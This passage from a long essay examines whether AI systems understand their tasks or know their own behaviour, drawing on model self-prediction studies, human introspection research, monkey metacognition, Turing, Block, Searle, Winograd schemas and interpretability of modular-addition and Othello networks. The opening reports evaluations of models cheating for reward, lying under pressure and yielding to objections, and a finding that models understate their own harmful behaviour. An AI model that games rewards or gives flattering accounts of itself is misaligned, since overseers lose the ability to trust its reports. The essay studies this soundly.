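*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked models about behaviour they already had, and the results were much worse. The study tested six small or medium-sized models and three leading ones, with each leading model run both with and without written reasoning, making twelve entries in all. Nine evaluations measured behaviour such as bias, cheating for a reward and lying under pressure. In one, a user objected after a model answered an exam question correctly, and the researchers recorded how often the model gave in for each exam subject. They then asked the model to predict these rates. A model that ranked the subjects correctly would get a high correlation between its predicted and actual rates.

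| What the prediction came from | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, with its record on other parts of the test | 0.19 |
| A different model, with the same record | 0.28 |
| The model on itself, with the exact test items | 0.24 |
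| The model on AI agents in general, with the exact test items | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, with the exact test items | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The figure of 0.24 is not evidence of self-knowledge, because the models did no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general, which gave 0.28. Suppose a model correctly predicts that it will give in more often on law than on arithmetic. If most AI assistants do the same, it could have learned this from reading about them. Only a better result on the question about itself would point to self-knowledge. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is too small to show that the general question works better. Each model's predictions also fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own, with correlations of 0.25 and 0.27 respectively.

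One might object that there was nothing individual to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much there was with

individual share = 1 − (r/c)²

where r is the correlation between a model's rates and the average of the other models' rates, and c is the highest correlation that even a perfect predictor could reach, given the noise in the measurements. If r were 0.6 and c were 0.9, about 56% of the reliable variation would be peculiar to that model. The estimates ran from about 4% for a test of which exam subjects models find hard to about 97% for tests of whether they follow a company's policies while carrying out tasks. On the policy tests there was plenty to know, although the models saw only the opening situation and had to forecast a long interaction from it.

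Asking models about themselves changed their answers in one respect. When a high rate of some behavior was harmful, they gave estimates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A model's assurance that it would not do something is therefore weak and slightly biased evidence.

When models saw the exact items, their predictions about themselves did contain a little information that was missing from other models' behaviour, with a partial correlation of 0.12. That could come from slight self-knowledge or from reading the items carefully.

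### Why both results can be right

The two studies measured different things. A model that chooses a condo for Macbeth has to apply Macbeth's weights, so it must compute something corresponding to them whenever it makes or imagines making such a choice. The rate at which a model gives in on law questions summarizes many conversations, and the model doesn't need it to respond in any of them. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that training can connect a report to something the model computes in a single response, but can only add a rate as a stored fact.

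A model's stored facts about its own behaviour can go out of date. In one study, four models fine-tuned on records of their own behaviour learned to predict the kind of behaviour in the records, but the fine-tuning also changed how they behaved. Their predictions therefore partly described how they had behaved before the fine-tuning.

The researchers agree that these studies need a control for general knowledge. Plunkett and colleagues used random weights, and their untuned models scored near zero. In a further experiment they removed this control and asked about 100 new agents. The models had to rely on their own ideas of what each agent would want, such as what Jean Valjean would want in a cereal. The correlations were 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.40 for GPT-4o-mini, and training in reporting raised them to 0.71 and 0.70. The benefit of the training therefore carries over to preferences that nobody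 installed. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because the models' choices for Valjean presumably rested on common sense, and a different model with the same common sense might have described the weights about as well.

A model can report why it made a choice if it has learned a definite rule and is asked about that rule. When asked how it behaves in general, it mostly describes AI assistants rather than itself.

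### People who misreport their reasons

People may share this problem with machines. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence that people have little or no direct access to the higher mental processes behind their responses. Sometimes people don't notice what influenced them, or they notice it but don't realise that it had any influence.

In the best-known case, shoppers judged the quality of identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When the researchers asked why, the shoppers talked about the fabric, and none mentioned position. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people in this situation rely on general beliefs about why someone prefers one thing to another. An onlooker who had never seen the shopper choose could have given the same explanation. Similarly, asking about AI agents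 in general worked as well as asking about the model itself.

People will even explain choices they did not make. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) study this effect, which they call choice blindness, in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*. A person picks the more attractive of two photographed faces, the experimenter secretly swaps the photographs, and the person is asked why they chose the face now in front of them. Many people don't notice the swap and give reasons for choosing that face.

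People do sometimes know their reasons. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran the human counterpart of the condo experiment. They estimated the weights people used when choosing between options with several attributes and compared them with the weights people reported. The average correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies, which was higher than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. The trained models' correlations of 0.74 and 0.75 fall inside that range, but the comparison is rough because the human figures average the correlations within each person, whereas the models' figures pool the weights of all the agents.

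*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking case are wrong about what introspection is supposed to be about. The argument has some merit, because a shopper could know that she chose one pair because it felt smoother to her without knowing that its place in the row had affected how it felt. The effect of position shows up only when someone compares many shoppers, so it is more like the rate at which a model gives in to objections than like a weight on ceiling height.

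The top level of understanding therefore can't require a complete account of what caused a choice, or people would seldom reach it. A reasonable standard is that an explanation of a choice should be more accurate than an informed outsider's guess, and should change when the reasons for the choice change. If a pathologist says she called a slide malignant because of the invading cells, she should give a different verdict and a different reason when shown the same image without those cells.

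### Letting an animal decline the question

A pigeon can't give a report of any kind, but an experimenter can add one more option to its menu, which is to decline the trial. An animal that has some information about how likely it is to be right should decline the trials it would fail. Hampton, in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, discusses an experiment of this sort on rhesus monkeys, first published in 2001. Each trial had the following stages:

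1. The monkey saw a picture on a touchscreen.
2. It waited through a delay, often long enough to forget the picture.
3. On two thirds of trials, it chose between taking a memory test and declining it. On the other third it had to take the test.
4. In the test, it had to find the picture among distractors.

A right choice earned a peanut and a wrong one earned nothing. Declining earned an ordinary food pellet, which the monkeys liked less.

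Suppose that a monkey remembers the picture on 60% of trials and otherwise guesses among four options. If it has to take every test, it will get 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 70% right. If it can decline tests, it will still get 70% of the ones it accepts right if it declines at random, but 100% if it declines exactly when it has forgotten. Higher accuracy on tests the monkey chooses to take than on tests it has to take is therefore evidence that its refusals depend on its memory.

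The real monkeys were more accurate on the tests they chose than on those they had to take. They declined more often after long delays, and nearly always declined on trials where the experimenter had shown no picture.

Crystal and Foote, in *Metacognition in animals*, argue that none of this requires an animal to know anything about its own memory. They apply a model by David Smith and colleagues in which each possible response has a strength and the strongest one wins. The strength of responding from memory fades with time, for example as e^(−t/τ), where t is the delay and τ sets how fast the memory fades. The decline response has a small constant strength θ, because it has always earned some food. The animal therefore declines when

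e^(−t/τ) < θ, which means t > τ ln(1/θ)

With τ = 60 seconds and θ = 0.2, the animal would start to decline the test after about 97 seconds. Memories also vary in strength from trial to trial, and when one is weak, the animal declines even after a short delay. It therefore takes the test mostly when its memory is stronger, which makes it more accurate on the tests it takes. When there was no picture, its last memory is from the previous trial and has almost gone, so it declines then too.

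Hampton rules out several simpler explanations. The monkeys had to accept or decline before the test pictures appeared, so they couldn't have been reacting to their own hesitation over the pictures, and an urge to touch a particular picture couldn't have competed with the urge to decline. The pictures changed daily, so the monkeys couldn't have learned that certain ones were hard. Hampton tentatively concludes that some form of introspection is the most likely remaining explanation. Crystal and Foote reply that a weak memory could itself trigger the decline response, without the monkey also judging that the memory is weak.

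Training could also explain why animals decline tests. According to *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, animals typically need many hundreds of trials before they use the decline option strategically, which is enough time to learn from rewards when to decline. Templer and Hampton (2011) addressed this by checking whether monkeys' refusals carried over to several new kinds of test, and their title gives their conclusion: *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*. In *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024) reported a consensus that great apes and some macaques monitor their own cognition, and that simple associative learning doesn't fully explain the results. They also note that people use outside cues to judge their own knowledge, so an animal's use of such cues doesn't prove that it can't monitor its own cognition.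 When Hampton reviewed such tests in 2009, pigeons had not reliably passed them.

An engineer could easily build a machine that passes by having an image classifier decline any slide on which its highest probability is below 80%. If the probabilities are roughly accurate, the classifier will do better on the slides it accepts than on the whole set, which is the same pattern the monkeys showed. Yet one added line of code would hardly give it knowledge of what it is doing. Subias and colleagues, crediting the psychologist Josef Perner, describe the underlying difficulty as distinguishing being in a state from knowing that one is in it. The classifier is in a state of uncertainty, and its rule responds to that state.

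Even read generously, the opt-out test covers only part of the top level. A pigeon that declined the slides it was going to get wrong would have some information about its chances of getting grain. But it could still have none about tissue, since declining is equally useful whether the left key means "malignant" or "contains purple".

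## Whether tests from outside could ever be enough

An image classifier with one added line of code could pass an opt-out test without knowing what it is doing. Philosophers have long argued over whether every test of behaviour has the same weakness. If a simple machine could give all the right responses and understand nothing, right responses alone could never prove understanding. Most of the arguments concern conversation, which is harder than choosing among given answers, so if a perfect conversation can't prove understanding, a perfect multiple-choice score can't either.

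### Turing's case for judging by performance

Turing (1950) began *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" but soon replaced it, because answering it from the ordinary use of "machine" and "think" would amount to taking an opinion poll, which he considered absurd. He proposed a game instead. A man and a woman in another room answer an interrogator's written questions. The man pretends to be the woman, and the interrogator tries to tell them apart. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version now known as the Turing test, the interrogator questions a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the interrogator can't reliably tell which is which.

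In Turing's test, the questions can be about anything, and there is no list of answers to choose from. In a 1952 radio discussion, Turing said that the jury should judge many times and sometimes be talking to a real man, so that the result wouldn't rest on a single lucky conversation. He treated passing as sufficient for the purpose but not necessary, since a machine might think so differently from us that it failed.

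Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, explains the disagreement over the test with two comparisons. A boy can fake a cold, because a cold has a hidden cause and coughing is only a symptom. But nobody can fake fluency in Italian through an hour of perfect conversation, because being able to talk like that is fluency. People who accept Turing's test think intelligence is like fluency, and people who reject it think intelligence is like a cold. Ryle, who looked for skill in the range of what someone can do, belongs with the first group.

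### A conversation by lookup table

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, describes a machine that would pass the test by looking up every reply. Suppose that the test lasts an hour. A person can type only so many sentences in that time, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. A team of programmers lists all those in which the machine's side makes sense, perhaps by writing what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. The machine then works like this:

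1. The interrogator types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The interrogator types C, and the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B, C.
4. The two continue in this way until the hour is up.

Block's machine has a stored, sensible reply to whatever the interrogator types, yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers had already thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had outlined the same objection in 1956, pointing out that a machine with a stored response to every possible input would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking without thinking in the usual sense.

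Block's machine is a counterexample to the claim that being able to respond sensibly to any series of remarks is enough for intelligence. Longer tests would not remove the objection, because even someone who knew how the machine would reply to every possible question could not conclude that it was intelligent. Whether behaviour is intelligent therefore depends partly on what produces it.

The argument allows that machines might think, and that a thinking thing might work differently from people. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and turn out to have different psychological mechanisms. He says it would be chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent. He also accepts that people normally judge intelligence by performance, and claims only that performance can mislead. In one of his examples, a man plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying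 each one's moves against the other, so his games are no evidence that he can play chess.

### The Chinese room

Block's objection applies to one very simple kind of program. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argues that running a program, however sophisticated, is never enough for understanding. One of his targets was a program that answered questions about stories. In a story where a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying, the program could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so.

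Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a Chinese story, some questions about it and a rulebook in English. He follows the rules to choose which Chinese symbols to hand back, identifying them only by their shapes. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he has no idea that the story is about a hamburger. A computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand the story either.

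According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a larger system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word. Some defenders say that a second system inside the man would understand Chinese even though the man did not. Searle objects that the man's English-speaking side knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the supposed Chinese side knows only which squiggle follows which. He says the systems reply assumes what it has to prove. But he also assumes that nothing in the man can understand Chinese unless the man can tell that he does, which his opponents deny.

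The robot reply is that a computer could understand if it controlled a robot that saw with a camera, walked about and hammered nails. Searle imagines himself inside the robot. The camera's signals reach him as more Chinese symbols, and the symbols he hands back move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know either fact. He adds that anyone who makes this reply has already conceded that understanding takes more than manipulating symbols. If a robot behaved just like a person, he says, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to believe that it had a mind, until we learned that a program explained its behaviour.

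Others object that we know other people's minds only through their behaviour, so we should judge computers the same way. Searle replies that his question is what understanding is, not how we detect it. That may be fair in philosophy, but anyone judging a real system also has to know how to detect understanding.

Searle's argument applies equally to a program that has only ever picked letters and to one that has had explanations, criticism and years of conversation. It wouldn't apply to pigeons, because their behaviour doesn't come from running a program on a computer, and Searle readily attributes mental states to apes and dogs. Anyone who accepts the argument can conclude without any tests that a classifier doesn't understand tumours, but the argument doesn't help those who reject it to distinguish a classifier that follows its task from one that uses a shortcut.

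### The size of the table

Block's machine could never exist. A table covering every exchange of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 would need 10,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰ entries, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Most of those sequences are nonsense, so the figure is too high for real conversation. Block quotes an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, which gives 10¹⁵⁰ ways to fill 100 words. He then assumes that only 10¹⁵ of these sentences make sense, a number he admits is arbitrary. That still leaves 10⁷⁵ possibilities, far more than the roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms in the Earth. For an hour's test with 100 sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possibilities.

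Levesque's *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009) makes the same point with arithmetic, which is easier to analyse than Chinese. A person who can't add sits in a room and receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. A book in the room has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The person uses the first number to find the chapter and the second to find the section, and eventually reaches a page with the sum printed on it. The person isn't adding, but the book would need 10²⁰⁰ entries. A book with 10²⁰ entries would be useless, because it would have only a 1 in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of containing a random list.

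| Task | Inputs a complete table must cover |
|---|---|
| 10,000 fixed exam questions | 10⁴ |
| Adding two ten-digit numbers | 10²⁰ |
| Adding twenty ten-digit numbers | 10²⁰⁰ |
| Any 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 10⁴⁰⁰ |

A thin pamphlet would work much better. It contains the sums of all pairs of single digits and a procedure for adding the columns from right to left, carrying as needed. Levesque argues that someone who memorises the pamphlet has really learned to add, because the same procedure works for longer lists and longer numbers with hardly any change. He thinks any method that can handle twenty numbers without a table will have to take them apart and combine the pieces, which is what adding is. If lookup can't fake something as simple as a sum, he sees no reason to think it could fake unrestricted conversation in Chinese.

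This argument works well against tables but less well against Searle, whose rulebook could be compact. Adding is a procedure on symbols, so someone who follows the procedure is adding. But understanding a story about a hamburger also seems to involve knowing what the words refer to. Levesque himself says that the person with the pamphlet may not realise that the marks are numbers or that they are adding them. Such a person would be following the task without reaching the top of the four levels, which is knowing what they are doing.

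Block anticipated the objection about size. He replied that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is refuting a claim about what intelligence is. That is a good reply to someone who defines intelligence as a capacity to respond sensibly. But someone assessing a real system can ignore explanations that need more storage than the universe has.

### What random questions can rule out

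A test covers only a tiny share of the possible questions, so a machine with a small table might seem able to pass by luck. Shieber shows that this is very unlikely if the tester chooses the questions at random. Suppose that a machine can answer at most half of all possible questions. The probability that it gets more than 75% of k random ones right is below

e^(−k/16)

A machine with answers to only half of the possible questions has about a 1 in 500 chance of passing a test of 100 questions, and about a 1 in 10²⁷ chance with 1,000. So a machine that keeps passing almost certainly has answers to more than half of all possible questions, including ones nobody asked.

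Shieber puts the storage capacity of the universe at no more than 10²⁰⁰ bits. English carries about one bit of information per character, so a text of b characters can take about 2ᵇ forms. This number exceeds 10²⁰⁰ at about 670 characters, or roughly 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. A machine that can handle longer conversations can't be looking up its replies in a table. Even if the capacity estimate were too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the conversation would need to be only about 800 words long.

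The limit is lower still because a machine has to fetch its answers from storage, and no signal travels faster than light. In a supplement to *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) calculates that the longest test any memorising machine could pass lasts about 27 seconds. For a machine with a radius of one mile and a more realistic storage density, the limit would be less than six seconds.

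These results depend on the tester choosing questions freely from a wide range and keeping them secret. Someone who only reads the transcript can't know whether that happened. Shieber's example is a rigged demonstration in which the questioner keeps to topics the program can handle. A score on published questions has the same weakness, since the system may have already seen them. The tester must also make sure the system isn't passing the questions to someone else, like the man who played two grandmasters by relaying each one's moves to the other.

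Random questions can also miss a rare kind of failure, such as the 15-puzzle model's trouble with a nearly finished board. Shieber's calculation shows what share of the questions a system can answer, but not which ones it can't.

### Ten thousand answers in 2.5 kilobytes

The size argument is much weaker when the training is narrow. Naming one of four options takes two bits, so the answers to 10,000 four-option questions take at most 20,000 bits, or 2.5 kilobytes, about a page of typed text. The system also has to recognise each question, which it could do with a short code computed from the wording. With 32 bits for each code, the whole table would take 42.5 kilobytes. A language model with seven billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes 14 gigabytes, over 300,000 times as much.

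Memory alone can therefore explain a perfect score on the training questions. The system may have done more than memorise the answers, but we can't tell from the score. The pigeons that learned 20 images of breast masses and failed on new ones had to remember at most 20 bits of answers.

New questions easily rule out such a table. A system with only 10,000 stored answers would have to guess on the new ones, and its chance of getting at least 50 out of 100 right would be about 1 in 15 million. Making sure the questions are new is harder. Nobody can check all of a large language model's pretraining data, and a question may be a reworded version of one in that data.

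Tasks with a vast number of possible inputs avoid this problem. There are about 10²⁰⁰ possible lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. Training could have covered only a negligible share of them, so a list picked at random is almost certainly new, and the tester doesn't need to know what was in the training data. Few subjects allow this. It would be hard to produce 10²⁰⁰ different questions about tumours that each needed real medical knowledge.

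### Shortcuts that are small enough to exist

Even when a lookup table is impossible, a system may be using a compact shortcut. Suppose that someone turns Levesque's sums into two-option questions, with the right total and a wrong one whose digits are random. A person could add only the last digits of the twenty numbers and pick the total that ended correctly. The two totals would end in the same digit one time in ten, and the person would then have to guess, so they would be right

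0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95%

of the time. There are still 10²⁰⁰ possible lists, so the high score would rule out a table. It wouldn't show that the person could add long numbers. If every wrong total ended in the same digit as the right one, this method would do no better than chance.

A shortcut can also work in conversation for a while. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Block says a version of the program took only 200 lines of code. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private, but people who set out to test it soon saw through it.

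Block suggests that a machine could combine such tricks with a fairly small table and converse as well as most people do. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) argues that the objection must use an exhaustive table instead. That seems right, because the objection works only if the machine obviously isn't intelligent. We can see that a complete table isn't intelligent, but nobody knows what tricks good enough to pass a long test would be like. They might include so much of what people know that calling them tricks would be misleading.

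The same issue came up in a discussion of exams for people taught by an AI system. *True understanding comes from passing exams*, a forum post, proposes asking one question chosen at random from a set too large for even a machine to memorise. The post argues that passing would take "some sort of compression or understanding or simplification". A commenter objected that the AI system might compress a table of answers into a form that people could memorise. The reply was that understanding helps a human mind to use such a compressed table. That is probably true, but the argument depends on the limits of human memory and wouldn't apply to every machine.

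Compression and understanding are hard to separate in general. The rules of addition compress Levesque's impossible book into a pamphlet, and they are what a pupil should learn. The last-digit method is even shorter, but it fails when the wrong answers are changed to end in the same digit as the right one. A tester can rule out a shortcut by using cases where it gives the wrong answer, but has to think of the shortcut first. Evidence about what happens inside the system may reveal shortcuts that no tester thought of.

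### Winograd schemas

Levesque later tried to design short questions that no system could answer by a shortcut. In 2011 he proposed a test based on Winograd schemas, named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. A typical one says that a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too big, and asks whether the trophy or the suitcase is too big. The answer is the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", the answer becomes the suitcase. As with the paired Go positions, a system that ignores the changed word gets only half of the questions right. People answer easily because they know how objects fit into containers.

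The wording of a question can also let a system answer correctly without working out what happened. In the invented sentences "The knife cut the butter because it was sharp" and "The knife cut the butter because it was soft," a system could decide what "it" refers to by associating "sharp" with knives and "soft" with butter. The trophy and suitcase example avoids this, since neither object is especially associated with being big or small.

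According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to do better than chance on the Winograd Schema Challenge got 57.1% of the original 285 questions right in 2018. In 2019 a version of the language model RoBERTa reached 90.1%, about as good as people. Corrected for guessing, the two scores correspond to knowing about 14% and 80% of the answers. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that several systems had passed 90% by 2019. These were pretrained language models that researchers had fine-tuned on similar problems, so their success came from training to choose among answers, added to earlier training on a wide range of text.

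In most cases, these systems were responding to the information that was supposed to decide the answer, not just exploiting the wording. A system that gets 90% of paired questions right must get both versions right in at least 80% of the pairs, even if every mistake falls in a different pair. In those pairs, it changes its answer when the important word changes.

It is less clear that they knew why a large trophy doesn't fit into a small suitcase. They could have learned subtler associations in training, including from the many similar problems used to fine-tune them. They could also have memorized the answers, because the original questions were on a public website and all 285 answers, at one bit each, fit in 36 bytes. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* concludes that the test, like the Turing test, had weaknesses that a system could exploit without human-level intelligence.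 The high scores don't prove that any particular system did so.

Some researchers proposed making the test harder by having the system also pick the correct explanation from a list. This would rule out systems that could choose the right object but not the right reason, although good questions would be even harder to write. The system would also still be choosing among given answers, and further training could teach it which explanations to pick. If it explained its answer in its own words instead, someone would have to decide whether the explanation was right and whether it had anything to do with how the system chose.

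## Looking inside a system trained only to choose

If asking a system more questions doesn't show which of two explanations of its answers is correct, researchers can look at its activations, which are the numbers a network computes between its input and its answer. This has worked best on small networks with simple tasks, because researchers know in advance what a correct method would have to compute.

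### Addition modulo 113

Adding two numbers modulo 113 means adding them as usual and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to do this for numbers from 0 to 112. It had to pick one of 113 answers for each pair, and the training corrected only that pick. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

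There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest, as a lookup table would. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late improvement grokking. The higher accuracy ruled out a table of the training pairs, but it didn't show what the network was doing instead.

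Nanda and colleagues worked that out from the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The network treats each number as an angle, as if the 113 numbers were spaced around a clock face:

1. It turns a and b into the sines and cosines of the angles wa and wb, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number.
2. It combines these into the cosine and sine of the total angle, using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
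3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right remainder.
4. It does this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds up the results and picks the answer with the highest total.

The network doesn't need a separate step to take the remainder, because adding 113 to a number turns the angle through k full circles and leaves it pointing the same way. It does need several values of k to distinguish the right answer from wrong ones that score almost as high. With k = 14 alone, an answer off by 8 would score 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. If all five values counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and that wrong one about 1.4.

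The first evidence for this account was that patterns with these five frequencies appeared throughout the network. Such patterns could have been a by-product, so the researchers also removed or replaced parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network clearly worse, while removing all the others reduced its loss by 70%. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons in one layer with simple formulas in sines and cosines left accuracy unchanged. When the researchers kept only the activity that should be irrelevant if their account is right, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 expected from guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

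The network had been building this method long before its test accuracy improved. Nanda and colleagues measured how much its success on the training pairs depended on the five frequencies at each stage. For the first 1,400 passes, it was memorising. Over the next 8,000, the trigonometric method took over, although accuracy hardly changed. The network lost what it had memorised only after that, and its test accuracy jumped. Someone who tested it after 9,000 passes would have seen it fail on new pairs and concluded that it had only memorised the training pairs.

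The feedback on its picks can't fully explain the change, since the memorised answers already scored nearly full marks. The training also penalised large weights, and the trigonometric method needs smaller weights than memorising does. Without this penalty or something similar, the networks never switched. Selection training can therefore produce either a memorised list or a general method from the same questions and feedback, depending on what else the training favours.

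*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports a related method, based on the same trigonometric identities, in a model that produces its answers as images. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier findings that different training settings can lead to different mechanisms for the same sums.

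Researchers can also miss a simple method by describing it in the wrong terms. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use a confusing mix of frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that they turn multiplication into addition, and that a different mathematical transform makes this clear. Modulo 7, for example, 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so the network can multiply 2 by 6 by adding the exponents, which gives 3⁵ = 5.

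### A board that nobody showed the network

In the board game Othello, a player must trap a line of the opponent's discs between a newly placed disc and another of their own. The trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on discs all over the board, many of which have changed colour several times.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It was given only the list of squares played so far, not the board or the rules, and had to predict the next square from 60 options. In new games, its first choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. The researchers trained another version on games that excluded one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so it wasn't recalling games.

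The network could have been keeping track of the board, or it could have learned many associations between moves. To find out, the researchers used probes, which are small separate programs that learn to read something from a network's activations, in this case whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probe misread 1.7% of squares, or about one square per board. A probe can work out part of the board by itself, so the researchers also trained probes on a network with random weights, and these misread about 26% of squares.

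These probes were fairly complex. Simpler ones, which could only take weighted sums of the activations, misread at least 20% of squares. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that weighted sums work if the probe classifies squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of black, white or empty. The network has to predict moves for both players in turn, and this way of storing the board lets it use the same rules for both.

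A probe can show that the activations contain the board, but not that the network uses it. Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations:

1. They read the board from the activations partway through a game.
2. They picked one square and adjusted the activations until the probe read it differently, for example as black instead of white.
3. They repeated the adjustment in each later layer, because the network partly restored the original board from activations they had left alone.
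4. They compared the network's new predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board.

Suppose a row contains a black disc, a white disc and an empty square. Black can play on the empty square and trap the white disc. If an edit makes the white disc black, there is nothing left to trap, so the network should stop predicting that move unless it traps discs in another direction. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, reports that the predictions followed the edited boards, even boards that no legal game could produce. Associations between moves can't easily explain this, because the list of moves stayed the same. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a simpler edit that also changed the predictions. It pushed the activations for an empty square in the direction that stands for "mine".

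The result holds for more than one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

### One rule or many

A network can keep track of the board and still lack a general grasp of the rules. In a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, Jennifer Lin and colleagues argued that Othello-GPT had learned "a bag of heuristics", meaning many narrow rules that each cover a few situations. A person applies one rule about trapping discs everywhere on the board, while the network might have a separate rule for each square and direction, such as one that makes C4 legal if D4 is "yours" and E4 is "mine".

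The two descriptions are compatible, because many local rules could draw on the same internal board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating the board and then using it to predict legal moves, with individual neurons that respond to particular patterns of discs. If the local rules covered every case, the network would play exactly as if it had the general rule. Its play would differ only where a local rule was missing, as with KataGo's rings.

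*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that Othello-GPT gets less reliable as a game goes on. The total probability it gives to illegal moves stays low but reaches 7.1% by move 58. Li and colleagues' error rate of 0.01% counted only the network's first choice, so the two figures don't conflict. Cao and colleagues also trained probes that could detect from the activations whether a move was legal and, if not, which rule it broke. Even without such training, a measure of how far the activations shift from move to move ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one 68% of the time.

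Ryle's boy, who learned chess without hearing the rules, protested when his opponent broke one. Othello-GPT cannot protest, but its activations differ when a move breaks a rule. Cao and colleagues have not yet tested whether the network uses this difference. They also cite an earlier finding that a version trained on real championship games sometimes predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. Experts avoid most legal moves, so that version could do quite well by learning what experts tend to play.

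*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the board helps such networks learn something new. The researchers gave every board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and used a few labelled examples to train networks that had already been trained on Othello. A network that relied on the board position should give the same label to two games that end in the same position. For this consistency, where 1 is perfect, a network of the same general type as Othello-GPT scored 0.70, and one with no prior training on Othello scored 0.71.

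Networks that did better on this test with arbitrary labels and on a companion measure also did better on more natural tasks, such as predicting which player had more discs. Vafa and colleagues also trained networks to predict the board. The predicted boards often contained mistakes but still had exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. The researchers concluded that the networks often recover just "enough of" the board to predict legal moves.

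The original training rewarded Othello-GPT only for telling apart boards with different legal moves, since two boards with the same legal moves call for the same prediction. The editing experiments show that its choices depend on the position of the discs, which is good evidence that it follows its task. Vafa and colleagues' results count against the next level, grasping the subject matter, because that would also involve using the board for related tasks.

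### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues did a similar experiment with planets. They trained a network on 10 million simulated orbital sequences to predict each planet's next position, choosing from 7,000 intervals for each coordinate. Its predictions were almost perfect. Someone who knew Newton's law of gravitation could have made the same predictions by working out the force on each planet, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them.

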